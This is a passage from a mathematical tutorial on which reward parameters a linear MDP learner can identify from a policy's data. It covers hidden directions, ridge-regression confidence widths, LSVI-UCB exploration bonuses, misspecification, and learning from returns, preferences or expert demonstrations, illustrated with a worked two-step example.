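If θ_1 is instead (0.9, 0.1, 0.9), the policy's action at x still earns ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and nothing else the learner observes changes. But the reward for the untried action at x rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With the same second step, its total value rises from 0.45 to 0.9 + 0.35 = 1.25, while the policy's action is still worth 0.85. So the two processes produce identical data, but the policy's action is better at x under the original parameter and the untried action is better under the new one.

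If the learner knows the transitions and knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of the untried action could be anything from 0.35 to 1.35. If the learner knows the reward bounds but not the transitions, and u and v are the only possible next states, the action might always lead to u, worth 0.2 under the policy, or always to v, worth 0.5. Its value could then be anything from 0.2 to 1.5.

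### What the data imply about untried actions

An action's reward can be known even though the policy never takes it. At v, the untried action has features (0, 1, 0), and

(0, 1, 0) = 2 × (½, ½, 0) − (1, 0, 0).

The rewards of the policy's actions at v and u are 0.5 and 0.2, so the untried action has reward 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. At u, the untried action has features (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal to U_2, and its reward could be any number between 0 and 1.

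The figure of 0.8 depends on the linear model, and these data can barely test that model. The two feature vectors that the policy visits at step 2 are linearly independent, so for any pair of rewards, some θ_2 fits both. Only the limits on rewards could show that the model is wrong. For example, if the policy's action at v had given a reward of 0.9, the same calculation would have given the untried action a reward of 1.6, which is above the maximum. A direct test of linearity requires the policy to visit more pairs with distinct features than U_h has dimensions.

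Most feature vectors are neither inside the visited span nor orthogonal to it. In general, the mean reward is

φ(s,a)·θ_h = φ(s,a)^∥·θ_h^∥ + φ(s,a)^⊥·θ_h^⊥,

and the data determine the first term only. A third action at x with features (¼, ¼, ½) would earn 0.25 plus half of the unknown third coordinate. Since the action with features (0, 0, 1) earns exactly that coordinate, it lies between 0 and 1, and the third action's reward lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

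The data can also determine a sum of rewards without determining the individual rewards. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, study linear bandits, the one-step version of the problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and there are no states. They split the parameter in the same way, into its projection onto one arm's feature vector and an orthogonal remainder. In their example, the arms have features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the parameter is (1, 1). A learner who only picks the first arm sees an average reward of 1 and can conclude that the parameter is (α, 1) for some unknown α. The average rewards of the second and third arms are then 2 + α and 2 − α. These add up to 4 whatever α is, because the two feature vectors add up to (0, 4), a multiple of the first arm's features. At least one of the two arms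 therefore has an average reward of 2 or more, so the learner can be sure that the first arm is not the best without trying another.

Limits on rewards can occasionally determine rewards that the span leaves undetermined. If rewards in this bandit could not be negative and the first arm's reward were 0, the other two rewards would add up to 0, so both would be 0. The lemma allows any hidden component because it requires only that the parameters match the observed rewards, without imposing such limits. However, if there are finitely many state-action pairs, every reward lies strictly between 0 and 1, and ‖θ_h‖ < √d, then any sufficiently small hidden change satisfies the limits, so the hidden component remains unidentifiable.

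### Visible, hidden but reachable, and unreachable directions

Only some hidden directions can affect a decision. The reachable span at step h is the subspace spanned by the features that at least one policy can reach. It contains the visited span U_h and may be smaller than the full d-dimensional space. The parameter space therefore has up to three mutually orthogonal parts: the visited span, the directions in the reachable span that are orthogonal to the visited span, and the directions orthogonal to the reachable span. In the example, these parts are as follows.

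| Step | Direction | Kind | Rewards that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | visible | policy's action at x |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | hidden but reachable | other action at x |
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | unreachable | none |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | visible | policy's actions at u and v, other action at v |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | hidden but reachable | other action at u |

An unreachable direction never affects any policy's return, because the return is a sum of inner products φ̄_h·θ_h and every policy's average feature vector φ̄_h lies in the reachable span. When θ_1 changes from (0.4, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.1, 0.9), the changes to the first two coordinates form a multiple of (1, −1, 0), which is unreachable, so any change in return comes from the third coordinate. Reachability depends on where episodes begin, so a new starting state could make a previously unreachable direction affect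 returns.

Only hidden directions that are reachable can mislead a learner, and an optimal policy can have them too. In *Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs*, Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2021) study the condition that the features the optimal policy visits span all features that any policy can reach. They call such features universally spanning optimal features, or UniSOFT.

The two-step example fails the condition. Under the original rewards, the optimal policy takes the action with features (½, ½, 0) at x, so it covers one of the two reachable dimensions at step 1. At step 2, it takes the actions with features (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which cover two of the three reachable dimensions.

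Papini and colleagues study a learner that chooses its own policies in a process with finitely many states, linear rewards with Gaussian noise and a unique optimal policy. They prove that if the condition fails, no algorithm can keep its total regret in that process below a fixed constant, however many episodes it plays, and also achieve regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes in every process with the same transitions and different reward parameters. A learner that settled on the optimal policy would never rule out that a reachable alternative is better, so it has to keep trying suboptimal actions. The theorem holds even when the learner knows the transitions.

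### Tabular processes and randomised policies

With one-hot features, U_h consists of the coordinates of the visited pairs. The visible component is the part of the reward table that π has sampled, and the hidden component is the rest. So in the two-step example, a tabular learner would have no information about the reward of the untried action at v, which the linear model fixes at 0.8.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a tabular example in which the data cover every state except one, s_1. The reward at s_1 is then unidentifiable, and so is the value function of every policy, including the optimal one, because a value function includes a value for s_1. The expected return of a policy can still be identifiable if the data cover all of its trajectories. Similarly, the expected return of π in a linear MDP is always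 identifiable from π's own data, because φ̄_h lies in U_h.

The lemma covers deterministic policies, but the proof extends to randomised ones with two changes. U_h must contain the features of every action that π takes with positive probability, and the policy's average feature vector at s′ replaces φ(s′,π(s′)), as in the recursion. If π reaches s′, this average is a combination of vectors in U_{h+1}, so the second case still holds, and the first case doesn't change.

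U_h should be built from the features of individual actions, not from their average. Suppose π visits only one state, where it chooses equally often between two actions with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (½, ½), which spans one dimension. But the learner sees which action earned which reward, so it can estimate both coordinates of the reward parameter.

A policy's trajectories determine the reward of any state-action pair it visits with positive probability, however small. If the policy in the two-step example took the other action at x once in a thousand episodes, U_1 would include (0, 0, 1) and the reward of 0.1 would become identifiable, although estimating it well would take many episodes. A policy that takes every action with positive probability in every state reaches all reachable pairs, so it has no hidden but reachable directions. A deterministic policy can sometimes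 cover the reachable span too, if it passes through enough different states.

### Endless episodes

The discounted setting has no last step from which to work backward, so the correspondence needs a different proof. Suppose the data come from the long-run distribution of the process under π. The current features φ and the next features φ′ then have the same distribution. With Σ = E[φφᵀ] and C = E[φφ′ᵀ], the value weights satisfy

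(Σ − γC) w = E[φr].

If Σ is singular, this equation has infinitely many solutions. Let z be the difference between two of them, so that (Σ − γC) z = 0. Multiplying by zᵀ gives

E[(φ·z)²] = γ E[(φ·z)(φ′·z)] ≤ γ E[(φ·z)²],

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz combined with the equal distributions of φ and φ′. Since γ is below 1, both sides must be zero. So z is orthogonal to the visited features, and all solutions have the same visible component.

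Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, prove this for features of states. They also prove that linear temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the weights after every transition, converges to this set of solutions with probability one. Most earlier convergence proofs assumed linearly independent features, an assumption Wang and Zhang consider unrealistic, partly because independence is usually impossible to guarantee when a neural network produces the features.

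Each update in this algorithm adds a multiple of the current feature vector to the weights, so the hidden component keeps its starting value. Two runs that start from different weights will end up with the same estimated value for every state whose features lie in the visited span, even if the policy never visits that state. Their estimates for any other state may differ, because they depend partly on the starting weights.

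The inequality above can fail when the data come from a policy other than the one under evaluation, because φ′ can then be systematically larger than φ. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) shows that in this case, under the weaker assumption that only the Q-function is linear, Σ − γC can be singular even when the data cover all d directions. A broad class of linear estimators then fails, even with infinite data. In a linear MDP, Σ − γC is invertible whenever the data cover all directions. Σ⁻¹C then equals the continuation matrix M, and I − γM is invertible because the eigenvalues of M are at most 1 in absolute value.

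### Why "orthogonal" depends on the coordinates

The split into visible and hidden components uses right angles, and right angles depend on how one writes down the features. Suppose an analyst replaces each feature vector (φ_1, φ_2, φ_3) by (φ_1 + φ_3, φ_2, φ_3), and each parameter (θ_1, θ_2, θ_3) by (θ_1, θ_2, θ_3 − θ_1), where the subscripts now number coordinates. Every inner product stays the same, so this is another description of the same process. (Dividing all features by √2 and multiplying all parameters by √2 restores the limit on feature length and does not affect the argument.)

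In the new coordinates, the policy's action at x still has features (½, ½, 0), and the step-1 parameter becomes (0.4, 0.6, −0.3). Its visible component is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the old coordinates. Projecting in the old coordinates gave (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead. Both vectors predict a reward of 0.5 for the policy's action. For the untried action at x, the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0, while the true reward is 0.1.

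The predictions of ridge regression depend on the coordinates the analyst chooses. Ridge regression always returns a vector in the visited span, so it estimates the hidden component as exactly zero in those coordinates. With plenty of data and a small penalty, it would predict a reward near 0 for the untried action under the first description and near 0.5 under the second.

Predictions inside the visited span don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The equation (0, 1, 0) = 2 × (½, ½, 0) − (1, 0, 0) remains true after any invertible linear change of features, so the untried action at v has reward 0.8 in any coordinates. Such a change also preserves the dimensions of the visited and reachable spans and the set of reward functions that fit the data. The choice of coordinates affects only which member of that set has a hidden component of zero.

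## How accurately can the visible part be estimated from finite data?

The formula θ_h^∥ = Σ_h⁺ E[φ_h r_h] uses exact averages over the policy's trajectories. A learner with n episodes has only noisy sample averages, and the noise affects some combinations of reward coefficients more than others. A few hundred episodes may be enough to estimate one combination, while another, equally identifiable, takes millions.

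### Ridge regression and the confidence width

At step h, ridge regression picks the vector θ that minimises

Σ_i (r_i − φ_i·θ)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where φ_i and r_i are the feature vector and reward in episode i, and λ > 0 sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i r_i, where Λ = Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ + λI.

With many episodes, Λ is close to nΣ_h + λI.

For any feature vector φ, the error in the predicted reward has two parts:

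φ·(θ̂ − θ_h) = φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i e_i − λ φᵀΛ⁻¹ θ_h,

where e_i is the noise in reward i. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the first part has standard deviation at most σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The second part is a bias due to the penalty, and its size is at most √λ ‖θ_h‖ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Both limits contain the factor √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), known as the confidence width of φ. A confidence interval for the reward is therefore the prediction plus or minus β times the width, where β depends on the noise, the penalty and the confidence level, but not on φ.

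Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples along φ. With one-hot features, this is the number of visits to the state-action pair plus λ. With other features, observing one pair also counts partly towards others.

The same width applies to the value weights of a fixed policy. The learner replaces each reward r_i with the total reward from step h onward, which is usually noisier because it can be as large as H.

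### The smallest positive eigenvalue

At step 2 of the two-step example, the policy meets (1, 0, 0) at u and (½, ½, 0) at v equally often, so the covariance Σ_2 has rows

(0.625, 0.125, 0)

(0.125, 0.125, 0)

(0, 0, 0).

Its eigenvalues are about 0.65, 0.10 and 0. On the visited span, its inverse has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 10).

When the penalty is small compared with the data, the predicted reward for a φ in the visited span has a variance of about σ²/n times φᵀΣ_2⁺φ. The factor φᵀΣ_2⁺φ is 2 for each of the policy's actions, because the learner sees each one in half of the episodes. The learner predicts the reward of the untried action at v as twice the estimated reward of the policy's action at v minus that of its action at u. Doubling an estimate multiplies its variance by 4, so the factor for the untried action is 4 × 2 + 2 = 10. If σ = 0.5, reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 200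 episodes for the policy's actions and 1,000 for the untried one.

The reciprocal of the smallest positive eigenvalue, about 10.5 here, is an upper bound on the variance factor of any unit vector in the visited span. The expected squared error of the whole visible component is σ²/n times the sum of the reciprocals of the positive eigenvalues. That sum is 12 here, so the weaker direction accounts for almost nine tenths of the error.

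Suppose the policy's action at v had features (0.9, 0.1, 0) instead. The visited span would be the same, so the untried action's reward would still be identifiable. But the two visited feature vectors would be nearly parallel, which would lower the smallest positive eigenvalue to about 0.003 and raise the variance factor for the untried action to 362. Estimating that action's reward with a standard error of 0.05 would then take about 36,000 episodes. With features (0.99, 0.01, 0), it would take about 4 million. Estimating the rewards of the policy's own actions to the same precision would take only 200 episodes in every case.

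The average variance factor over the state-action pairs a policy visits always equals the dimension of the visited span, so small eigenvalues do not raise this average. They matter for actions that the policy takes rarely or never.

A learner that can choose which feature vectors to sample can avoid large factors. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which implies that some sampling distribution keeps every available action's factor at or below d. In the example, sampling (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) equally often would reduce the factor for the untried action at v from 10 to 2.

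### Why the hidden component comes out as zero

Ridge regression shrinks each direction by a different amount. Along an eigenvector of Σ_h with eigenvalue κ, the estimate retains on average about

nκ / (nκ + λ)

of the true component. If κ is positive, this fraction approaches 1 as n grows. If κ is zero, the fraction is zero for every n. The minimisation gives the same answer: a hidden component cannot improve the fit, but it does increase the penalty.

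The next table applies this to step 2 with λ = 1, assuming the episodes split evenly between u and v. Each cell gives the average prediction, with the confidence width in brackets.

| Action | True reward | 10 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy's, at u | 0.2 | 0.24 (0.39) | 0.21 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.04) |
| policy's, at v | 0.5 | 0.33 (0.34) | 0.47 (0.14) | 0.50 (0.04) |
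| other, at v | 0.8 | 0.42 (0.70) | 0.73 (0.30) | 0.79 (0.10) |
| other, at u | 0.6 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |

After 1,000 episodes, an agent that trusted these predictions would correctly switch to the other action at v. At u it would keep the policy's action, which has a reward of 0.2, because it predicts a reward of 0 for an action whose true reward is 0.6.

The predicted zero is a default of the method, not evidence about the action. It depends on the choice of coordinates, and its effect on the agent's choice depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the rewards lie between −1 and 0, the policy's action at u has reward −0.8, and the other action has reward −0.4. Ridge regression still predicts 0 for the other action, so the agent would now choose it. The trajectories contain the same information, and the choice changes only because zero was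 the worst possible reward on the old scale and is the best possible reward on the new one.

The confidence width reveals the problem, but resampling the data does not. The width stays at 1, and the effective number of samples along (0, 0, 1) stays at λ = 1, all of it from the penalty. Every sample of the policy's trajectories gives a prediction of exactly 0 for the other action at u, so a bootstrap (re-estimating from random resamples of the data) would give a standard error of zero.

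A related default occurs with learned features. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) studies forward-backward representations, which an agent learns without rewards and later uses to summarise any new reward function in d numbers. This summary is linear in the rewards, so if there are more than d state-action pairs, some nonzero reward functions have a summary of zero, the same as no reward at all. The paper proves that for some rewards, the error in the predicted optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large. The features in that setting cannot represent the reward, whereas those in the two-step example can, but the policy never samples the relevant direction.

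### Using the width to explore

LSVI-UCB, short for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds, is the algorithm behind the regret bound of Jin and colleagues. It uses the width to decide which actions to try. Before each episode, it works backward from the last step and does the following at each step h:

1. It runs a ridge regression over all past episodes, with the reward plus the estimated value of the best next action as the target.
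2. It adds β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) to each predicted Q-value as an exploration bonus, and caps the result at H.

In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest resulting value. With λ = 1 and β of order dH, up to logarithmic factors, these values are with high probability upper bounds on the optimal Q-values.

In state u after 1,000 episodes, the policy's action has a value of about 0.2 + 0.04β and the other action has a value of β, both before the cap. If β is above about 0.21, the agent tries the other action and discovers the reward of 0.6. The theory's choice of β is well above this threshold.

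Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove three lemmas about the size of this bonus at a fixed step. Suppose the learner has visited each state-action pair in a set, such as the pairs visited by one policy, at least n times.

- Lemma B.1: for a pair in the set, the bonus is at most β/√n. The n visits alone contribute nφφᵀ to Λ, so the effective number of samples along φ is at least n.
- Lemma B.2: for any other pair whose features lie in the span of the set, the bonus is at most bβ/√n, where b depends on how the features combine. For the untried action at v, the coefficients are 2 and −1, and the proof gives b = √10. The exact constant for a small penalty is √5.
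- Lemma B.3: for a pair whose features lie outside the span, the bonus is at least β(b₁/√(m + λ) − b₂/√n), where m is the total number of visits to pairs outside the set, and b₁ and b₂ are constants.

The proof of Lemma B.3 splits φ into a part inside the span and a part orthogonal to it. Visits to pairs in the set add nothing to Λ along the orthogonal part, so only the penalty and the m visits to pairs outside the set can reduce the width there. For the other action at u, with λ = 1, the width after m tries is 1/√(m + 1). Reducing it to 0.1 takes 99 tries of that action, no matter how often the agent has followed the policy.

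In the version of LSVI-UCB that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues analyse, the penalty λ grows as the square root of the number of episodes. The width outside the span therefore shrinks slowly, even if the missing actions are never tried. But their β includes a term proportional to √λ, which cancels the shrinkage and keeps the bonus above a positive constant.

The regression takes more computation as episodes accumulate, because each episode changes the estimated next-step values and LSVI-UCB has to recompute the targets for all old transitions. John, Maniu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient, Low-Regret, Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, note that the algorithm's memory use grows linearly with the number of episodes and its running time quadratically. They propose variants that alternate between learning and discarding samples, and prove that the fixed-interval variant's average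 regret per episode still tends to zero.

Later algorithms use the data more efficiently. LSVI-UCB++ (He et al., 2023) gives less weight to observations with a high estimated variance. This lowers the regret over K episodes from about √(d³H⁴K) to about d√(H³K), which is nearly the best possible worst-case rate. In *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) show that algorithms using a bonus of this kind throughout learning can have regret of order d²H³/Δ, where Δ is the smallest positive gap between the value of the best action and that of another action in the same state. Their lower bound for all algorithms is of order dH³ log K/Δ, so a different method of exploration might reduce the regret by a factor of d. Their learner knows the rewards in advance, so this regret comes entirely from learning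 about the transitions.

A learner that cannot collect more data can subtract the width instead of adding it, as pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) does. According to the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), PEVI's guarantee against a comparison policy depends on the average width along that policy's trajectories.

### When the model is only roughly linear

More data reduces the error due to noise but not the error due to a wrong model. Jin and colleagues call a process ζ-approximately linear if some linear model matches every expected reward to within ζ and every transition distribution to within ζ in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). They prove that LSVI-UCB then has regret of order

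√(d³H³T) + ζdHT

over T time steps, up to logarithmic factors. The first term grows more slowly than T, but the second grows in proportion to it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term dominates once T exceeds dH/ζ². With d = 3, H = 2 and ζ = 0.01, that happens after 60,000 steps.

The algorithm needs a larger bonus to obtain this bound. In episode k, the multiplier β has an extra term proportional to ζH√(kd). The width along a well-sampled direction shrinks as 1/√k but the model error does not, so β has to grow.

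No algorithm can remove the term linear in T. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) gives a regret lower bound of order d√(HT) + ζ√d·HT for ζ-approximate linear MDPs, when T is large enough and ζ is at most 1/(4H). The upper and lower bounds on the misspecification term therefore differ by a factor of √d.

The width also determines how much a model error is magnified. Suppose each reward differs from φ·θ_h by at most ε. A calculation by Lattimore and colleagues shows that even without noise, the least-squares prediction can differ from φ·θ_h by as much as

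ε √(φᵀΣ_h⁺φ).

This expression does not contain n. For the untried action at v, the limit is about 3.2ε, and the actual worst case is 3ε because the prediction is twice one reward minus another. If the policy's action at v had features (0.9, 0.1, 0), the prediction would be ten times one reward minus nine times the other. The error could then reach 19ε, so errors of 0.01 in the rewards could shift the prediction by 0.19.

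Lattimore and colleagues show that a learner who can choose which actions to sample can find an action within order ε√d of the best by trying about d log log d actions. For some feature maps, guaranteeing a smaller multiple of ε requires trying a number of actions that grows exponentially with d. The average squared error on the distribution that generated the data is of order d/n + ε², which does not multiply ε by √d.

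Magnification can happen even when the policy visits every relevant pair, if it visits some rarely. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, consider predictors trained on one distribution and tested on another that gives any point at most C times as much weight. They construct cases in which least squares has a squared test error of almost Cε² even with infinite data, although another predictor in the same class has a squared test error of at most ε². Least squares picks the worse predictor because that predictor's errors are mostly where training data are rare.

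Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares each pair of predictors only at points where the two differ by more than a threshold. This keeps the squared test error at order ε² regardless of C, provided C is finite. But C is infinite for an action that the policy never takes. The guarantee therefore does not cover the untried action at v, whose reward the learner can predict only by extrapolating within the visited span.

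Adding features reduces ζ but increases d. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) shows that a broad class of transition models is approximately linear in random Fourier features (cosines with randomly drawn frequencies), with d of order 1/ζ². With this d, the term ζdHT in the regret bound of Jin and colleagues becomes HT/ζ, which grows as ζ shrinks and exceeds the largest possible regret, T. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for such generic features, although an algorithm may still do well in practice.

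### Learned features

In many applications, the learner must also estimate φ. A process that is linear in unknown features is called a low-rank MDP. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) studies these processes with an added constraint on the policy, and runs LSVI-UCB on features learned from the data collected so far. The confidence widths then depend on the estimated features, so they can change when the feature map does.

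Errors in the features can also make a hidden direction look visible. Suppose a learned map returns the true features of step 2 plus an independent random error with standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate. The covariance becomes Σ_2 + 0.0001·I, which has full rank. The third coordinate now has an eigenvalue of 0.0001 and a variance factor of 10,000, so its reward coefficient appears identifiable, though slow to estimate.

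An ordinary regression's estimate of the third coefficient would converge to 0 instead of the correct 0.6, because the feature errors are unrelated to the rewards. After a million episodes with σ = 0.5, the estimate would be about 0 with a standard error of 0.05. If the policy's true features varied by the same small amount, the covariance would be identical, but the estimate would converge to 0.6. The covariance matrix alone therefore doesn't show whether a direction is nearly hidden or is hidden with noise in it.

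The errors of a learned map may also be correlated with the errors of the linear reward model. The magnification factor along the third coordinate is √10,000 = 100, so if rewards deviate from linearity by up to 0.05, the estimated coefficient can be off by as much as 5, even though all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The visited span depends on the learned features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used contrastive representation learning (CTRL) to learn linear features for the simulated control tasks Mountain-Car, Half-Cheetah and Pendulum. The features differed from run to run, so their test for whether an attack could succeed with only a little reward tampering gave different answers for the same task.

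## What is lost when the learner sees only totals, comparisons or actions?

So far the learner has seen a reward after every action, but many sources of data contain less information. An examiner gives one mark for a whole performance, a customer says which of two attempts they prefer, and an expert acts without anyone recording the rewards.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) ranks data sources by how ambiguous they leave the reward. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if any two reward functions that produce the same data under f also produce the same data under g. This holds whenever one can compute g's data from f's, as one can compute a total from its parts.

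### Totals instead of single rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner who sees every state and action but only the total reward of each episode, and who estimates the rewards by least squares. If we stack the feature vectors of one episode into a single vector Φ = (φ_1, …, φ_H) of Hd numbers, and the reward parameters into Θ = (θ_1, …, θ_H) in the same way, the mean return of a trajectory is Φ·Θ. Estimating Θ from the returns is again a linear regression, with one row per episode, so the returns determine only the projection of Θ onto the span of the stacked feature vectors that the policy produces.

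This conclusion requires that the distribution of the noise not depend on the rewards at all, which is a stricter assumption than before. Suppose instead that each reward were an independent draw of 0 or 1. Two rewards with means of 0.5 and 0.2 would total 2 with probability 0.10, while means of 0.6 and 0.1 would give that total with probability 0.06. The spread of the totals would then carry information about the individual rewards.

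The policy π in the two-step example has two possible trajectories:

- through u, with Φ = (½, ½, 0, 1, 0, 0) and return 0.7
- through v, with Φ = (½, ½, 0, ½, ½, 0) and return 1.0.

The example has six parameters. The step-by-step rewards (0.5 at x, 0.2 at u and 0.5 at v) determine three dimensions of the parameter space, while the returns determine only two. If the reward at x rises by c and the rewards at u and v both fall by c, the returns are still 0.7 and 1.0. The limits on rewards narrow the range of c but do not determine it. The reward at u, 0.2 − c, cannot be negative, so c is at most 0.2. The linear model gives the untried action at v a reward of 0.8 − c, which cannot exceed 1, so c is at least −0.2.

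Every linear MDP has some of this freedom, because a constant reward is always linear in the features. Adding a constant c_h to every reward at step h changes no return if the constants sum to zero. Returns therefore determine at least H − 1 fewer dimensions than step-by-step rewards do. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) covers the cases in between, where the learner sees one total for each of m equal segments of an episode. By the same argument, these totals determine at least H − m fewer dimensions than step-by-step rewards do.

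Non-constant changes to the reward can also cancel. Any visited path into a state s can continue along any visited path out of s, so if all returns stay the same, the remaining changes must have the same sum, ψ_h(s), on every path out of s. The change at step h is then ψ_h(s) − ψ_{h+1}(s′), where s′ is the next state. In the example, x leads to both u and v, so ψ_2(u) = ψ_2(v). If episodes began in either of two states, one always leading to u and the other always to v, reward could move between steps independently on each path.

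A learner who knows that all steps share one parameter vector can sometimes rule out such shifts. In the example, a shared vector (p, q, s) must satisfy 1.5p + 0.5q = 0.7 and p + q = 1, so p = 0.2 and q = 0.8. These values give the correct rewards of 0.5 at x, 0.2 at u and 0.5 at v. But if the features are one-hot and each step visits different states, a single vector can still raise the rewards at one step and lower them at another.

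*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes this shared vector and also lets the learner choose its own policies. With known transitions, the paper's upper and lower bounds on regret over K episodes are both of order d√(HK), up to logarithmic factors, for any number of segments. Finer feedback therefore hardly helps this learner, because regret depends on the rewards only through the returns of policies, which totals measure directly.

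Unknown transitions make totals harder to use. The exploration bonus of LSVI-UCB relies on rewards for single feature vectors, but with totals the learner has sampled only sums of features. Liu and colleagues explain that this makes a bonus for single steps hard to control. A bonus for a whole segment does not fit into the Bellman equation because it depends on the history within the segment. Liu and colleagues instead draw the reward parameter at random from a distribution around its estimate, and keep the usual bonus for the transitions.

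### Labels, comparisons and averages

An evaluator might only call an episode good or bad. Suppose the probability of "good" is 1/(1 + e^{−G}), where G is the return. In the example, episodes through u are called good 67% of the time and episodes through v 73% of the time. Since the function is strictly increasing, these percentages determine the returns, 0.7 and 1.0, and so reveal the same two dimensions as the returns themselves.

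Labels can need far more data, however. At a return of 10 the curve is almost flat, and 99.995% of labels are "good". Liu and colleagues prove a regret lower bound of order

exp(H r_max / 2m) · d√(Km)

for m labels per episode, where r_max is the largest possible reward. If H r_max is 10, this is about 148 d√K with one label per episode, 17 d√K with two and 5 d√K with ten. They also let the learner choose where to cut each episode, and in their bound no division does better than equal segments. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, had already given an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret for a single label per episode. Their learner maximises the probability of a good label, while the learner of Liu and colleagues uses the labels to maximise expected return.

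People often find it easier to compare two episodes than to score one. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ to trajectory τ′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[Φ(τ) − Φ(τ′)]·Θ)).

With linear rewards, learning from preferences is therefore a logistic regression on differences of stacked feature vectors, and the data determine Θ only along the span of these differences. In a linear MDP, this span always has one dimension fewer than the span of the stacked vectors. Like the feature vectors themselves, the stacked vectors all lie on a hyperplane that does not pass through the origin, and taking differences removes the direction that leads from the origin to this hyperplane. Comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the returns, and the average score of a reward model fitted to them is a convention.

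In the example, the only nonzero difference, up to sign, is (0, 0, 0, −½, ½, 0), and its inner product with Θ is 0.3. People who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer the episode through v 57% of the time, and the learner can calculate the 0.3 from that frequency. If they never made mistakes, they would always prefer that episode, and the learner would find out only that the inner product is positive. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use error-free orderings as their example of comparison data.

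| Data from π | What they determine | Dimensions out of six |
|---|---|---|
| reward at every step | 0.5 at x, 0.2 at u, 0.5 at v | 3 |
| return of every episode | 0.7 through u, 1.0 through v | 2 |
| comparisons of episodes | v beats u by 0.3 | 1 |
| expected return | 0.85 | 1 |

The expected return is a single number, so it determines one dimension of the reward in any process. Its ambiguity cannot be ranked against that of comparisons, because neither can be computed from the other. Together they are as informative as the returns themselves. For example, if two equally likely trajectories have an average return of 0.85 and their returns differ by 0.3, the returns are 0.7 and 1.0.

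The weaker data are enough for some decisions. At v, switching from the policy's action to the other one changes the features by (0, 1, 0) − (½, ½, 0) = (−½, ½, 0). Comparisons determine the reward along this direction, so they show that the untried action is better by 0.3, although they do not determine its actual reward. The weaker data only require a larger sample. If reward noise has standard deviation 0.5 at each step, estimating this gap with a standard error of 0.05 takes 400 episodes with step-by-step rewards, 800 with returns, and, under the Bradley–Terry model, about 1,640 comparisons between an episode through u and one through v.

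### Watching an expert

Until now, we assumed no link between policy and reward, so the policy's choices were no evidence about θ_h. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes such a link and infers the reward from an expert's states and actions alone. Skalse and Abate analyse three common versions of this assumption, in which the expert is optimal, is more likely to choose actions with higher optimal values, or maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. All three simplify how people behave, and an error in the assumed link can cause an error in the inferred reward.

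The entropy bonus gives the cleanest theory. At each step the expert receives, on top of the reward, λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ_a π_h(a|s) log π_h(a|s). Its best policy is a softmax:

π_h(a|s) = exp([Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s)]/λ), where V_h(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_h(s,a)/λ).

Here Q_h(s,a) is the reward plus the expected value of V_{h+1} at the next state, and V_{H+1} is zero. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

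r_h(s,a) = λ log π_h(a|s) + V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′) | s,a].

An observer who knows the policy, the transitions and λ can compute everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V could be any function. To check this, let v_1, …, v_H be arbitrary functions, set v_{H+1} = 0, and define the reward by the formula with v in place of V. We then work backward from the last step. If V_{h+1} = v_{h+1}, then Q_h = λ log π_h + v_h. Since the action probabilities sum to one, the softmax formula returns V_h = v_h and the policy π_h. So each choice of v gives a different reward under which the expert would behave identically.

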